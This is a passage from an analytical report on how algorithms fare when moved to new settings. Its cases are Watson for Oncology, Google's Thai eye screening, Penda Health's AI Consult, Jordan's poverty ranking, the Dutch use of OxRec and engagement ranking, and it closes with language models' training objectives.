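A few specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained IBM's Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments. It learned from their preferences, whereas Epic's model learned from the actions of many clinicians. For each patient, Watson sorted the options into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". Hospitals in India, Thailand, South Korea and China then compared its advice with their own doctors' choices.

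Most of these studies had the same design. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) used past records of 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at a South Korean hospital to compare Watson's advice with the opinion of the hospital's team of specialists. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) did the same for bowel cancer. The table gives agreement rates from several other studies. Most are from the review in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and the Shanghai figure is from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, which covers 250 patients at one hospital.

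| Place | Breast cancer | Lung cancer | Cancer of the colon or rectum |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% (colon), 93% (rectum) |
| Thailand, first study | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 91% (Shanghai) |

Agreement on lung cancer was high in all three countries, while agreement on breast cancer varied more. A later Thai study of 590 patients found even larger differences between cancers in its review of past cases, from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. According to the review, disagreements in Thailand often came from regional guidelines, while those in China came mainly from economic constraints. These reasons suggest that the disagreements reflected local conditions more than a general weakness in how Watson assessed foreign patients, which would probably have lowered agreement more evenly.

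A high rate of agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice was under either "Recommended" or "For consideration". Under that rule, a program can agree with doctors more often just by listing more options. Some of the evidence also came partly from IBM, whose employees co-wrote *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), which compared Watson with a Bangkok hospital's decisions.

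Agreement between Watson and doctors does not show which was right. When a Chinese doctor rejected Watson's advice because the patient could not pay, the advice may have been medically correct. Whether the objective was misspecified depends on the intended goal. Suppose the drug preferred in New York gives patients 30 more months of life if they complete the treatment, and a cheaper drug gives 24. In New York, everybody completes the treatment. In the new country, half the patients run out of money partway through and gain only 12 months, so the preferred drug gives an average of 21 months, less than the cheaper drug. If the goal is to help these patients live as long as possible, a program that recommends the New York drug to all of them has the wrong objective.

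Watson's job could also be seen as stating the best treatment known to medicine and leaving the rest to the doctor. A doctor who knows which patients can pay would give the expensive drug to half of them and the cheaper one to the others, for an average of 27 months. On this view the objective was sound, and the high price created a use gap. The first reading seems better for a program that hospitals bought to help them choose treatments for their own patients. But the agreement rates fit both readings, and no comparison with doctors' choices could show which is right.

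The question is now mostly historical. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Google developed software that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye, and trained it mostly on photographs from the United States and India. Google then tried the software in Thailand, where nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes.

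The software's target still suited the new setting, because a damaged retina has much the same meaning in both places. Its predictions also remained accurate. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result during the visit, and regional specialists checked every photograph as a precaution. A panel of retina specialists provided the reference diagnosis. The software identified 91.4% of the patients whose sight was in danger, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, and was about as good as they were at clearing healthy patients.

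The problems were in the clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the work and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, and found that conditions there affected the software's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, a trade report on the study, mentions poor lighting, photographs the software could not grade, slow networks and the journeys patients had to make. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the larger study, adds faults with cameras and their operators and the lack of a universal electronic records system, and notes that none of these problems had a validated solution.

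This is mainly a use gap. The system was designed for a clinic that could take clear photographs and send them quickly. The problem would have remained even if the software had graded every usable photograph perfectly. In Heeks's terms, the gap was in technology and processes, much like the one in the electronic half of the Philippine health system.

However, the programme's rule for ungradable photographs may be wrong for a setting where the specialist is several hours away, even though the target is right. The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, to a specialist, on grounds that included disease, poor eyesight and an ungradable photograph. Referring a patient because of an ungradable photograph is cautious, and it causes little trouble when the specialist works in the same building. When the specialist is hours away, a healthy patient can lose a day's wages because the room was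 too dim for a clear photograph. The published total does not separate these referrals from the others, so it is unclear from that figure how many patients were affected in this way.

The larger study measured the software's accuracy but not how many patients went on to receive treatment or kept their sight. Google has since licensed the technology to companies in Thailand and India, which plan to offer it more widely.

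### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise founded in 2012, runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers with three-year diplomas in medicine treat most of the patients. Penda had been adapting decision software to these clinics for years before it used a language model. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda's first tool used fixed decision trees to give reminders about some common conditions. Care improved a great deal, partly because of other improvements Penda was making at the same time, but the rules could not cover the variety of patients. Penda then tried an early version of AI Consult, checked 100 randomly chosen cases for safety, and developed the tool further.

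The version that researchers later tested uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It runs in the background of the electronic patient record, reads what the officer types and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. The officer can accept the advice, copy parts of it into the notes or ignore it. Penda wrote instructions for GPT-4o rather than training a new model. The instructions describe the local setting, define how serious a problem must be for each colour, and tell GPT-4o to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines.

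In the first results, which covered 39,849 visits, clinical officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) then tested the tool in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, a missed diagnosis and death.

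Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. They found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

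The disappointing result seems to come more from a use gap than from poor advice, because the advice was usually good and the officers often left some of it unused. Six experienced Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

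A second explanation is that AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care. The tool receives only the written record and is instructed to find problems in it. The records did improve, with the odds of a higher expert rating about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes without changing the patient's care. The trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, or in how officers managed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Good notes may have become a weaker proxy for good care once a program was helping to write them. This is an inference, and Agweyu and colleagues are more optimistic. They regard better notes as a sign of better care that may eventually help patients, and suggest that 14 days may have been too short to see the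 effect.

It is also possible that little went wrong. About 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure whichever officer they saw, and Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. The tool might help more in a rural public clinic with weaker supervision, but Penda's instructions might not cover some of the conditions there.

Agweyu and colleagues warn that their result applies to one version of one model. OpenAI's *AI clinical copilot Penda Health* reports that scores on HealthBench, the company's medical test, doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3. A stronger model would probably give better advice, but it would help less with alerts that were already sound, where the difficulty was getting officers to act on them. OpenAI had provided computing credits and technical guidance, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda, but the doctors who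 judged treatment failures did not know which group each patient had been in.

### Which failures could local retraining have fixed?

The four systems needed different remedies, and retraining on local records would not have been the main remedy for any of them. The judgements in this table are inferences from the studies.

| System | Likely effect of retraining on local records of the same target | What else it needed |
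|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Smaller differences in accuracy between hospitals | A label that does not depend on staff noticing sepsis, and a threshold for each hospital |
| Watson for Oncology | More agreement with local doctors, whether or not they are right | A decision about whether cost and local guidelines belong in the goal |
| Thai eye screening | Perhaps fewer ungradable photographs | Better lighting and networks, and a referral rule that allows for travel |
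| AI Consult | Probably little | Officers who act on sound advice, and a measure of patients' health as well as of notes |

Retraining Watson could hide a problem. A version trained on Chinese doctors' choices would learn to recommend cheaper drugs to the kinds of patients who had been unable to pay, and its agreement rate would rise. If the government later subsidised the better drug, the program would keep recommending the cheaper one, much as the supermarket's program did with its bread orders.

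The sepsis model is the only case where a maker changed the target and researchers compared the old and new versions on the same patients. The comparison cannot show how much the new target contributed, because Epic changed the label, the type of model and the place of training together, and Wong and colleagues had no copy of the new version without local training. To separate these effects, researchers would also need to train a model locally on the old label and test the new label without local training. The study of the health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need came closer to isolating the target's effect, because only the target changed.

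Choosing an alert threshold is a separate problem from choosing the target and the training data. The second sepsis model had a better label and was trained locally, but four health systems still needed different thresholds, ranging from 14 to 37, to catch the same share of septic patients. Hospitals may also have aims other than equal sensitivity. One with few nurses may prefer to miss more cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it can't settle that choice from its past records.

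## What happened when welfare, justice and social-media algorithms were moved?

The developers and buyers of medical AI mostly agree that patients should get better, even if they disagree about how to measure it. In welfare, justice and social media, people also disagree about what a system is for. Some want Jordan's cash programme to find the poorest families, while others think no formula should choose between poor families. A judge, a suspect and a victim may want different things from a score that predicts reoffending. An objective can serve one of these goals and fail another, so whether it is misspecified depends partly on whose goal it is judged against.

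### Jordan's poverty ranking

In 2019 Jordan's government launched Takaful, now officially called the Unified Cash Transfer, with loans and technical help from the World Bank. The programme pays each selected poor household at least 40 dinars (US$56) a month. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

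The National Aid Fund, the agency that runs the programme, chooses between them with a proxy means test. This is a formula that estimates a family's income from facts that officials can check more easily than income itself. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, describe how it works. Its designers fitted a statistical model to a Jordanian household survey from 2017/18, which gave each indicator a weight. The agency applies these weights to an applicant's household to estimate its income, and then calculates

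X = max(estimated income, reported income) / household size.

Households with an X below 119.2 dinars per person per month qualify, unless one of eleven further filters excludes them. The agency told Human Rights Watch that it uses 57 indicators, on topics such as housing, illness, livestock, cars, and electricity and water use. It takes most of the data from a national registry that links the records of more than 30 public bodies.

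Suppose a family of five reports an income of 400 dinars, and the model estimates 620, partly because the family owns an old car. X is 620 / 5 = 124, so the family gets nothing. If the estimate without the car were 580, X would be 116 and the family would qualify.

Jordan adopted a method that the World Bank has supported in many countries, but the formula itself was not brought from another country. A World Bank fact sheet states that Jordan's government developed it, while Janz and Nimeh describe it as a joint product with the Bank and Jordan's statistics department. The model used a survey taken before the pandemic to inform decisions made after it. There was also a social gap between the officials in Amman and the households they were ranking.

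### What the indicators took for granted

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, about half of them with people who had applied for Takaful. It did not draw a representative sample, so the interviews cannot show how often the formula picks the wrong families. They are better evidence of which assumptions could fail and how.

One assumption is that families who use more electricity are better off. Nearly everyone who discussed their usage with Human Rights Watch reported 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. The organisation points out that poor families may use more because they live in badly insulated flats and cannot afford to replace old appliances. In a 2020 study of Amman, almost three quarters of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed had poor insulation.

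Cars raise a similar problem. Residents of al-Burbaita, a poor village in the south, use old cars to fetch water and firewood, and some cannot always pay for fuel. Owning a car there may reflect a missing water supply as much as wealth. One community activist registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name to help them qualify. Each transfer makes car ownership a slightly worse indicator of wealth without changing how anybody lives, which is the effect Goodhart's law describes.

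A model fitted to newer or more detailed data might reduce these faults in the estimate. If the goal is to relieve hardship, other faults would remain even with perfect predictions of every family's income, because income is only a proxy for hardship. Two families with the same income per person get the same rank, even if one of them is repaying a debt. A tailor in Amman, for example, had borrowed 12,000 dinars to cover his electricity, rent and other basic needs.

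Using the higher of two incomes in the formula creates another fault that retraining would not fix. The rule is a sensible defence against people who hide their earnings, but it works only if nobody overstates their income. The application form gave people a reason to overstate it. Applicants told Human Rights Watch that the online portal rejected forms on which living expenses exceeded income. The agency disputed this, saying that expenses could exceed income by about 20%. It had introduced the limit after finding that many people declared no income but high expenses.

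Even under the agency's version, many honest answers would fail. Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of 460. Relatives abroad sometimes made up the difference. He got his application through by lowering the expenses he reported. Ten applicants said they had either done the same or inflated their income.

Overstating income does no harm if the model's estimate is higher. But suppose a family of five really has 500 dinars, the model estimates 450, and the family reports 650 to get past the form. X is then 130, and the family loses a payment it would have qualified for with its true income of 100 dinars per person. This flaw is inferred from the published formula and the applicants' accounts of the form, and the interviews do not establish that it affected anyone. "Ibrahim", who lived with his wife and four children, falsely reported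 300 dinars, but that is only 50 per person and would not have disqualified him by itself.

The agency knew about the limit because it had chosen it. Staff in the stationery shops where many people get help with their applications also knew how the limit affected people's answers. One who had helped applicants since 2019 called the requirement unrealistic.

### Who counts as a member of the household

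For the formula's denominator, the agency counts only the Jordanian members of a household. Jordanian women, unlike men, generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and several children usually counts as a household of one.

Fatima, who lived in East Amman, had an Egyptian husband and four children, and the family's income was about 300 dinars a month. That is 50 dinars per person for a household of six, far below the 2022 cut-off, but 300 dinars per person, far above the cut-off, if only Fatima is counted. The agency rejected her all three times she reapplied, without telling her why. Its estimate of her income may have differed from hers, so this calculation shows only how much the counting rule can matter.

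The agency knew about the families this rule excludes. An emergency version of Takaful had accepted families like Fatima's during the pandemic, and she had received payments from it. The agency replied that its programmes were for Jordanian households and that an Islamic charity fund was open to others. The formula works roughly as intended if the goal is to support poor citizens, but it is badly misspecified if the goal is to support poor families living in Jordan. Better data cannot settle which goal the programme should pursue.

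### The replies, and what has changed since

The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was among Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty. Its fact sheet estimates that in 2021 the programme reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points and inequality by 0.7 points, more than anything else in the government's budget. These figures do not address Human Rights Watch's criticism, because a programme can achieve this and still miss many of the families who need it most.

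The two sides also disagree about transparency. The Bank states that applicants can see their score and the reasons for exclusion. People interviewed described a message saying they were "not among the poorest". The agency refused to publish the full list of indicators and their weights, which it said were constantly changing. It also said that owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars excludes a family, but that no other single indicator does, and that about a quarter of the families it pays own cars.

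According to the government, the Bank had checked the formula in a simulation with household survey data, and the formula approximated poverty well. This is useful evidence of its average accuracy, but the designers had fitted the model to a survey from the same series, and such a test cannot reveal hardships that the survey does not record.

Janz and Nimeh later studied the programme's effects using registry data on 205,665 households. They compared families just on either side of the cut-off, who should be similar in most other ways. After two years, children in families that received payments were more likely to be in school, and the heads of those families were more likely to be working. But the families' estimated income per person, excluding the payment, was about 11% lower than that of families who had narrowly missed out. People may have avoided buying a car or other assets for fear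 of losing the money, though Janz and Nimeh could not test this. They also suggest that the payments may have replaced other income or been too small to invest.

They could not establish whether the programme had reduced poverty either. Jordan measures poverty by what people consume, and the registry has no data on consumption. So the agency can check an applicant's score every month without learning whether the score tracks poverty.

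Since 2023 the government has expanded the programme and the registry's reach. The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan (SEP)* (2025) describes a commitment to cover 30,000 more households in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the government also approved a plan to use the registry for five more services, including health insurance, energy support and help for people with disabilities, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). That summer, work was under way on a revised formula with newer survey data. In January 2026, Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reported that a new Jordanian Social Registry was due by June 2026, about half a year late.

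These changes should help some of the families that the old formula missed. But Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to stop ranking families and instead pay benefits to everyone in broad groups such as children and older people. A consultancy it quotes estimated that a modest scheme would cost under 1% of national income in its first year. Using one registry for more services is also risky, because if several of them use the same ranking, a family ranked wrongly could lose health insurance and energy support as well as cash.

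### A Swedish reoffending score in the Netherlands

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, is much closer to a transferred system in the strict sense. Researchers at Oxford University developed it using records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. It uses thirteen characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend within two years. Dutch probation officers consult it about 43,500 times a year before they advise prosecutors and judges. For reoffending of any kind, an estimate between 30% and 50% counts as medium risk, and anything higher counts as high risk.

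The fullest account of its use is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), which the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published in February 2026. Inspectors read the program code, the training material and the scientific studies, and interviewed staff.

Before adopting OxRec, the probation service commissioned the developers to test the tool on Dutch offenders. The AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis models, was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The tool also overestimated the risk of reoffending. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, but reoffended less.

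The developers responded by recalibrating the model, which lowered everybody's estimate in the same way. Suppose the original model gives one person a 60% risk and another 40%. Halving everybody's odds changes these estimates to 43% and 25%. The new estimates may be right on average, but the first person still ranks above the second, even if the second is the greater risk in the Netherlands. To correct the order, the developers would have had to retrain the model by estimating the weight of each characteristic again from Dutch records.

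There was reason to expect the weights to change, because eleven of the thirteen characteristics were defined differently in the two countries. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after children. If regular pay is what lowers the risk, a Dutch volunteer gets a reduction that the Swedish data do not support. The developers thought such differences might have contributed to the weaker results.

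Seena Fazel, the first author of the Dutch study, objected to the inspectorate's description, telling NL Times (2026) that it was wrong to say that OxRec "relies" on old Swedish data because his team had revised and adapted the model for the Netherlands and published the results. The Dutch study did change the estimates, but the relative weights of the characteristics still came from Swedish prisoners.

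### Errors that had nothing to do with Sweden

The inspectorate also found mistakes in the probation service's own software. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison. They had also entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both mistakes dated from 2018, when the service began using the tool.

The tool also lacked data on two characteristics. The service had removed migration background to avoid discriminating by ethnicity, and instead gave everybody 30.75% of its weight, matching the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It also treated everybody as free of severe mental illness and gave staff no way to enter a diagnosis, so the tool underestimated the risk for people who had such an illness.

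To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran about 2.9 million combinations of answers through both the faulty software and the published Dutch version of the model. For reoffending of any kind, the faulty software gave the wrong risk category in 21% of combinations, and two thirds of those wrong categories were too low. For violent reoffending, it gave the wrong category in 6% of combinations.

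The inspectors calculated the 21% by giving every combination of answers equal weight, although some must be far more common than others among real offenders. They also treated the recalibrated Dutch model as correct, so the comparison leaves out any error in that model. The 21% is therefore neither the share of offenders whom OxRec misjudged nor a measure of the harm done by using a Swedish tool, though news reports and politicians could easily read it as either. The fall in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.68 is better evidence of a gap between Sweden and the Netherlands, but even that partly reflects the changed definitions.

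The inspectorate did not examine how the errors affected advice or sentences, but the tool clearly had some influence. Officers' final judgement matched the tool's category in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, though they might often have reached the same view without it. Officers saw the score immediately before giving their own assessment, and a training podcast compared an officer's unaided judgement to tossing a coin.

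### What the reoffending score is for

*OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes the tool's purpose as helping staff estimate the likelihood of reoffending in a structured way. The tool's objective is reasonable for that purpose, and its loss of accuracy in the Netherlands is a prediction gap. Retraining on Dutch records would be a suitable remedy, and the service could have used the data from its original study or the records it had collected since 2018.

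But probation officers also have to advise which conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places, would make reoffending less likely. They cannot learn this from a risk score, just as a forecast of need does not show which patients will benefit most from extra care. Past supervision may also have affected who reoffended in the records, the decision dependency described earlier. The inspectorate did not raise this point, and a tool can still be useful for one part of an officer's job.

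The dispute over discrimination concerns a different goal. OxRec uses a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The government knew of the concern that August, when the minister argued in Rijksoverheid's *Antwoord op vragen over twijfels bij het gebruik van een bepaald risicotaxatie-instrument* (2020) that the tool selected by social and economic status, not by origin. The probation service said that the neighbourhood score changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average.

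The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, however, regards both characteristics as likely proxies for race or nationality, and allows their use only if they substantially improve the predictions, among other conditions. If the neighbourhood score makes almost no difference, it is hard to see how the score meets this condition. Nobody had tested the tool without the two characteristics. The inspectorate concluded that their current use was unlawful, although it did not measure whether OxRec had treated ethnic groups differently.

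Retraining would not resolve this dispute, because whether a court should hear a prediction based on someone's address is a legal and moral question. If Dutch police catch offenders more often in some neighbourhoods, a retrained model might give the neighbourhood score more weight and become more accurate at predicting recorded offences.

The service also used three tools from a North American research group for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Researchers had tested only one of them, STATIC-99R, on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002. It separated reoffenders from others reasonably well, but nobody had checked whether its estimated risks were correct in the Netherlands. Its "high" category starts at a risk of 19.6%, while OxRec's "high" category for reoffending of any kind starts at 50%. Officers saw only the word, not the percentage, so they could easily assume "high"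 meant the same in both tools.

The government paused OxRec after the report, the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) told parliament. The probation service is investigating possibly discriminatory elements in the tool, according to a record of parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The service had maintained that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning, and so had not prepared for the European Union's AI Act. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine where classical statistics ends and AI begins.

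### Engagement ranking without local safeguards

A social-media feed may depend on safeguards that exist only in some places, like the recommender that worked well only under its home country's regulators. Suppose a company ranks posts by engagement, the chance that a user will click, comment or share. Out of every 1,000 posts, 20 incite violence, and these attract the most engagement. In the company's home country, moderators and automatic classifiers remove 18 of them before anyone sees them. In a country whose language few moderators can read, they remove only 2. The ranking program then puts 18 posts that incite violence at the top of people's feeds instead of 2, and retraining it on local clicks would only make it better at finding such posts.

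Facebook's role in Myanmar and Ethiopia is the best-known dispute of this kind. In 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International argued in reports in 2022 and 2023 that Facebook's ranking had itself amplified hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar and Tigrayans in Ethiopia. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputes this. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case against Meta over the Ethiopian conflict.

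The two explanations call for different remedies. If the main problem was a lack of moderators, the company could keep its objective and hire people who know the language. If the problem was the ranking, moderators would always be trying to remove content that the program promotes. The objective would then be wrong in the home country too, though better safeguards there hide the fault.

### Would the same faults have occurred without a move?

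To judge how much a design-reality gap contributed to a fault, we can ask whether the fault would have appeared if the system had stayed where its designers built it. The answers in this table are inferences.

| Assumption that failed | Who could have known | Where the fault lay | Likely without a move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car or a high electricity bill means a family is better off (Jordan) | Local staff and applicants | Data | Yes, since the survey was Jordanian, though less often soon after it |
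| Nobody reports too high an income (Jordan) | The agency, which set the limit on expenses | Objective and institution | Yes |
| Only Jordanian members of a household count (Jordan) | The agency and lawmakers | Objective, by choice | Yes |
| Swedish weights suit Dutch offenders (OxRec) | The developers and the probation service, from their own study | Data | No |
| The software matches the published formula (OxRec) | Anyone who compared the two | Institution | Yes |
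| Moderators can catch what the ranking promotes (Facebook) | The company | Objective and institution | To a lesser extent |

Most of the answers are some form of yes, which makes a strong case that design-reality gaps were not the main cause. In Jordan, funding mattered more than the formula. With 400,000 applicants for 120,000 places, even a perfect ranking would have turned away at least 280,000 households. The agency had planned a cut-off of 123 dinars per person but lowered it to 119.2, partly because it lacked the funds, so a family correctly assessed at 121 dinars missed out. Excluding foreign spouses and children was a political choice, as neglecting the back office may have been in Kerala. The swapped formulas in the Netherlands would have given wrong answers in Sweden too.

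The gap model would be impossible to disprove if every failure of management counted as a gap. A defender of the model could count these failures as gaps, because OxRec's designers assumed an institution that would test its software, and the Dutch service did not. The narrower claim is easier to defend. A shortage of money explains why Jordan turned so many families away, while the choice of indicators helps to explain why the burden fell on a villager who needs a car to fetch water.

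The Dutch case also suggests that finding a gap does not ensure that anyone closes it. The probation service paid for a study that measured the loss of accuracy, and the developers published the result. The service then used the tool for about seven years without retraining or retesting it. Somebody knew about nearly every methodological weakness in the inspectorate's report, but the inspectorate found that knowledge about the algorithms was scattered across three organisations and that no single person or body was responsible for maintaining them.

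## Do general-purpose language models have the same problem?

OxRec and Jordan's poverty formula each estimate one quantity, which an inspector can find and question. General-purpose language models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, have no single target. The same model may draft a letter to a parent in Taipei and advise a farmer in Kenya, and users can change its task from one sentence to the next. But people rarely spell out what would make an answer good, so the model falls back on standards from its training, which can be as specific to one place as a Swedish reoffending score.

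### How a language model gets its objective

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text. For a passage made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, they adjust it to increase

Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

which is large when the model gives a high probability to each word in view of the words before it. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.) Predicting text is a proxy for knowledge and fluency. It favours whatever is common in the training text, and so the circumstances of the people who write most of it. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, cite a finding that over 80% of the content in Natural Questions, a widely used English dataset, comes from the United States. A model trained mostly on text like this will tend to treat American norms as the normal case.

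Next, people compare pairs of answers. Developers commonly use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score r, so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The raters have instructions from the company, but they still have to imagine who is asking. Suppose the question is "My child has had a fever since yesterday. What should I do?" Answer A recommends rest and fluids, and answer B recommends a malaria test today. Nine in ten raters live in countries without malaria, and 80% of them prefer A. The others live where malaria is common, and only 10% of them prefer A. Overall, A wins

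0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%

of the comparisons and gets the higher score. A language model that maximises this score perfectly will give answer A to every parent who asks in these words, including those for whom it is dangerous advice. More ratings from the same people would not help. But if the parent mentions that malaria is common in the area, nearly all the raters may choose B, and the model can learn to do so too. The same objective can therefore be sound for one wording of a question and misspecified for another.

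Developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The default behaviours are guesses about the typical user, and both documents let businesses and users change many of them within limits the developer sets. A document can tell a model to be helpful, but it cannot list what helps a teacher with sixty pupils and one textbook, so the model has to work this out from what it learned in the other stages.

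The last contribution comes from users and from the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. Penda Health's instructions to GPT-4o are a good example. But a prompt can't supply much knowledge that the model lacks. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model's wording may reflect a teacher's framing even when the model lacks the knowledge to act on it.

Studies of finished models suggest that the earlier stages have lasting effects. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reviews work in which models' answers to questions about values often resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European populations. Such results can't show whether the text, the raters or the written rules caused the resemblance.

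### Extra work for users in Kenya and Nigeria

Oyemike and colleagues surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria to measure what they call alignment debt, the extra work that falls on users when a system does not suit their circumstances. They could classify the answers of 385 people. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions of each type.

| Type of debt | Examples | Share of users | Kind of problem |
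|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | A system mishears an accent, or takes Western social norms for granted | 51.9% | Weak language coverage, or a wrong objective |
| Infrastructural | Answers load slowly, or cost more in mobile data than they are worth | 43.1% | Use gap |
| Epistemic | A model invents a source, or uses non-African reference points by default | 33.8% | Inaccuracy, or a wrong objective |
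| Interaction | Users have to learn special ways of phrasing requests | 14.0% | Mostly a use gap |

The shares add up to 143%, so the average user reported about 1.4 types.

The problems that concern the objective are those that would remain if the connection were fast and free and the model understood every accent and knew every fact. The infrastructural debt would disappear, and so would much of the rest. But the model might still offer an American example when it could give a Nigerian one, or understand a question perfectly and answer in a tone that people find judgemental. The survey's categories combine these cases with misheard accents and invented sources, so readers can tell from its figures that extra work is common, but not how much of it comes from a misspecified objective.

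Among people with epistemic debt, 91.5% checked the model's answers, compared with 80.8% of those without it. Infrastructural and interaction debt had little or no association with checking, as one would expect, since checking an answer doesn't fix problems such as slow page loading. People with more types of debt tended to consult more sources when they checked, but the correlation was weak (0.147).

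The survey has no comparison group in London or Chicago, where users also encounter invented sources and have to rephrase their requests. It also covers only people who use AI, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on it because of cost or language. Kenya and Nigeria differed in infrastructural and interaction debt, which is a reason not to design for "Africa" as one setting.

### Teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States

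Xiao and colleagues separated the problems more carefully, in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 30 schoolteachers who often used AI, ten in each place. They excluded failures unrelated to local culture, language or institutions, such as slow responses and ordinary made-up facts. They then sorted the rest by how hard the teacher had to work and whether the result was usable. The table shows how many teachers described each situation.

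| Situation | Effort and result | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to parents and students | Minor edits, usable | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Planning engaging activities | Minor edits, usable | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Writing assessment questions | Much rework, usable | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planning activities around local culture | Much rework, usable | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Using local languages and traditions missing from the training data | Not usable | 7 | 1 | 0 |
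| Asking about topics that filters or official rules block | Not usable | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The assessment questions come closest to a misspecified objective. One American high school teacher found that ChatGPT's questions mostly tested recall of facts, which was not demanding enough for his students. Another American, a special education teacher, got algebra questions for children of eight or nine. The questions met a general standard for test questions, and nobody complained that they were false or badly written, but they didn't suit the particular class. A teacher in Taiwan said that "ChatGPT can never know the nuances of each learner." Teachers closed the gap by naming the level they wanted, pasting in pages from the textbook, or rewriting the questions themselves.

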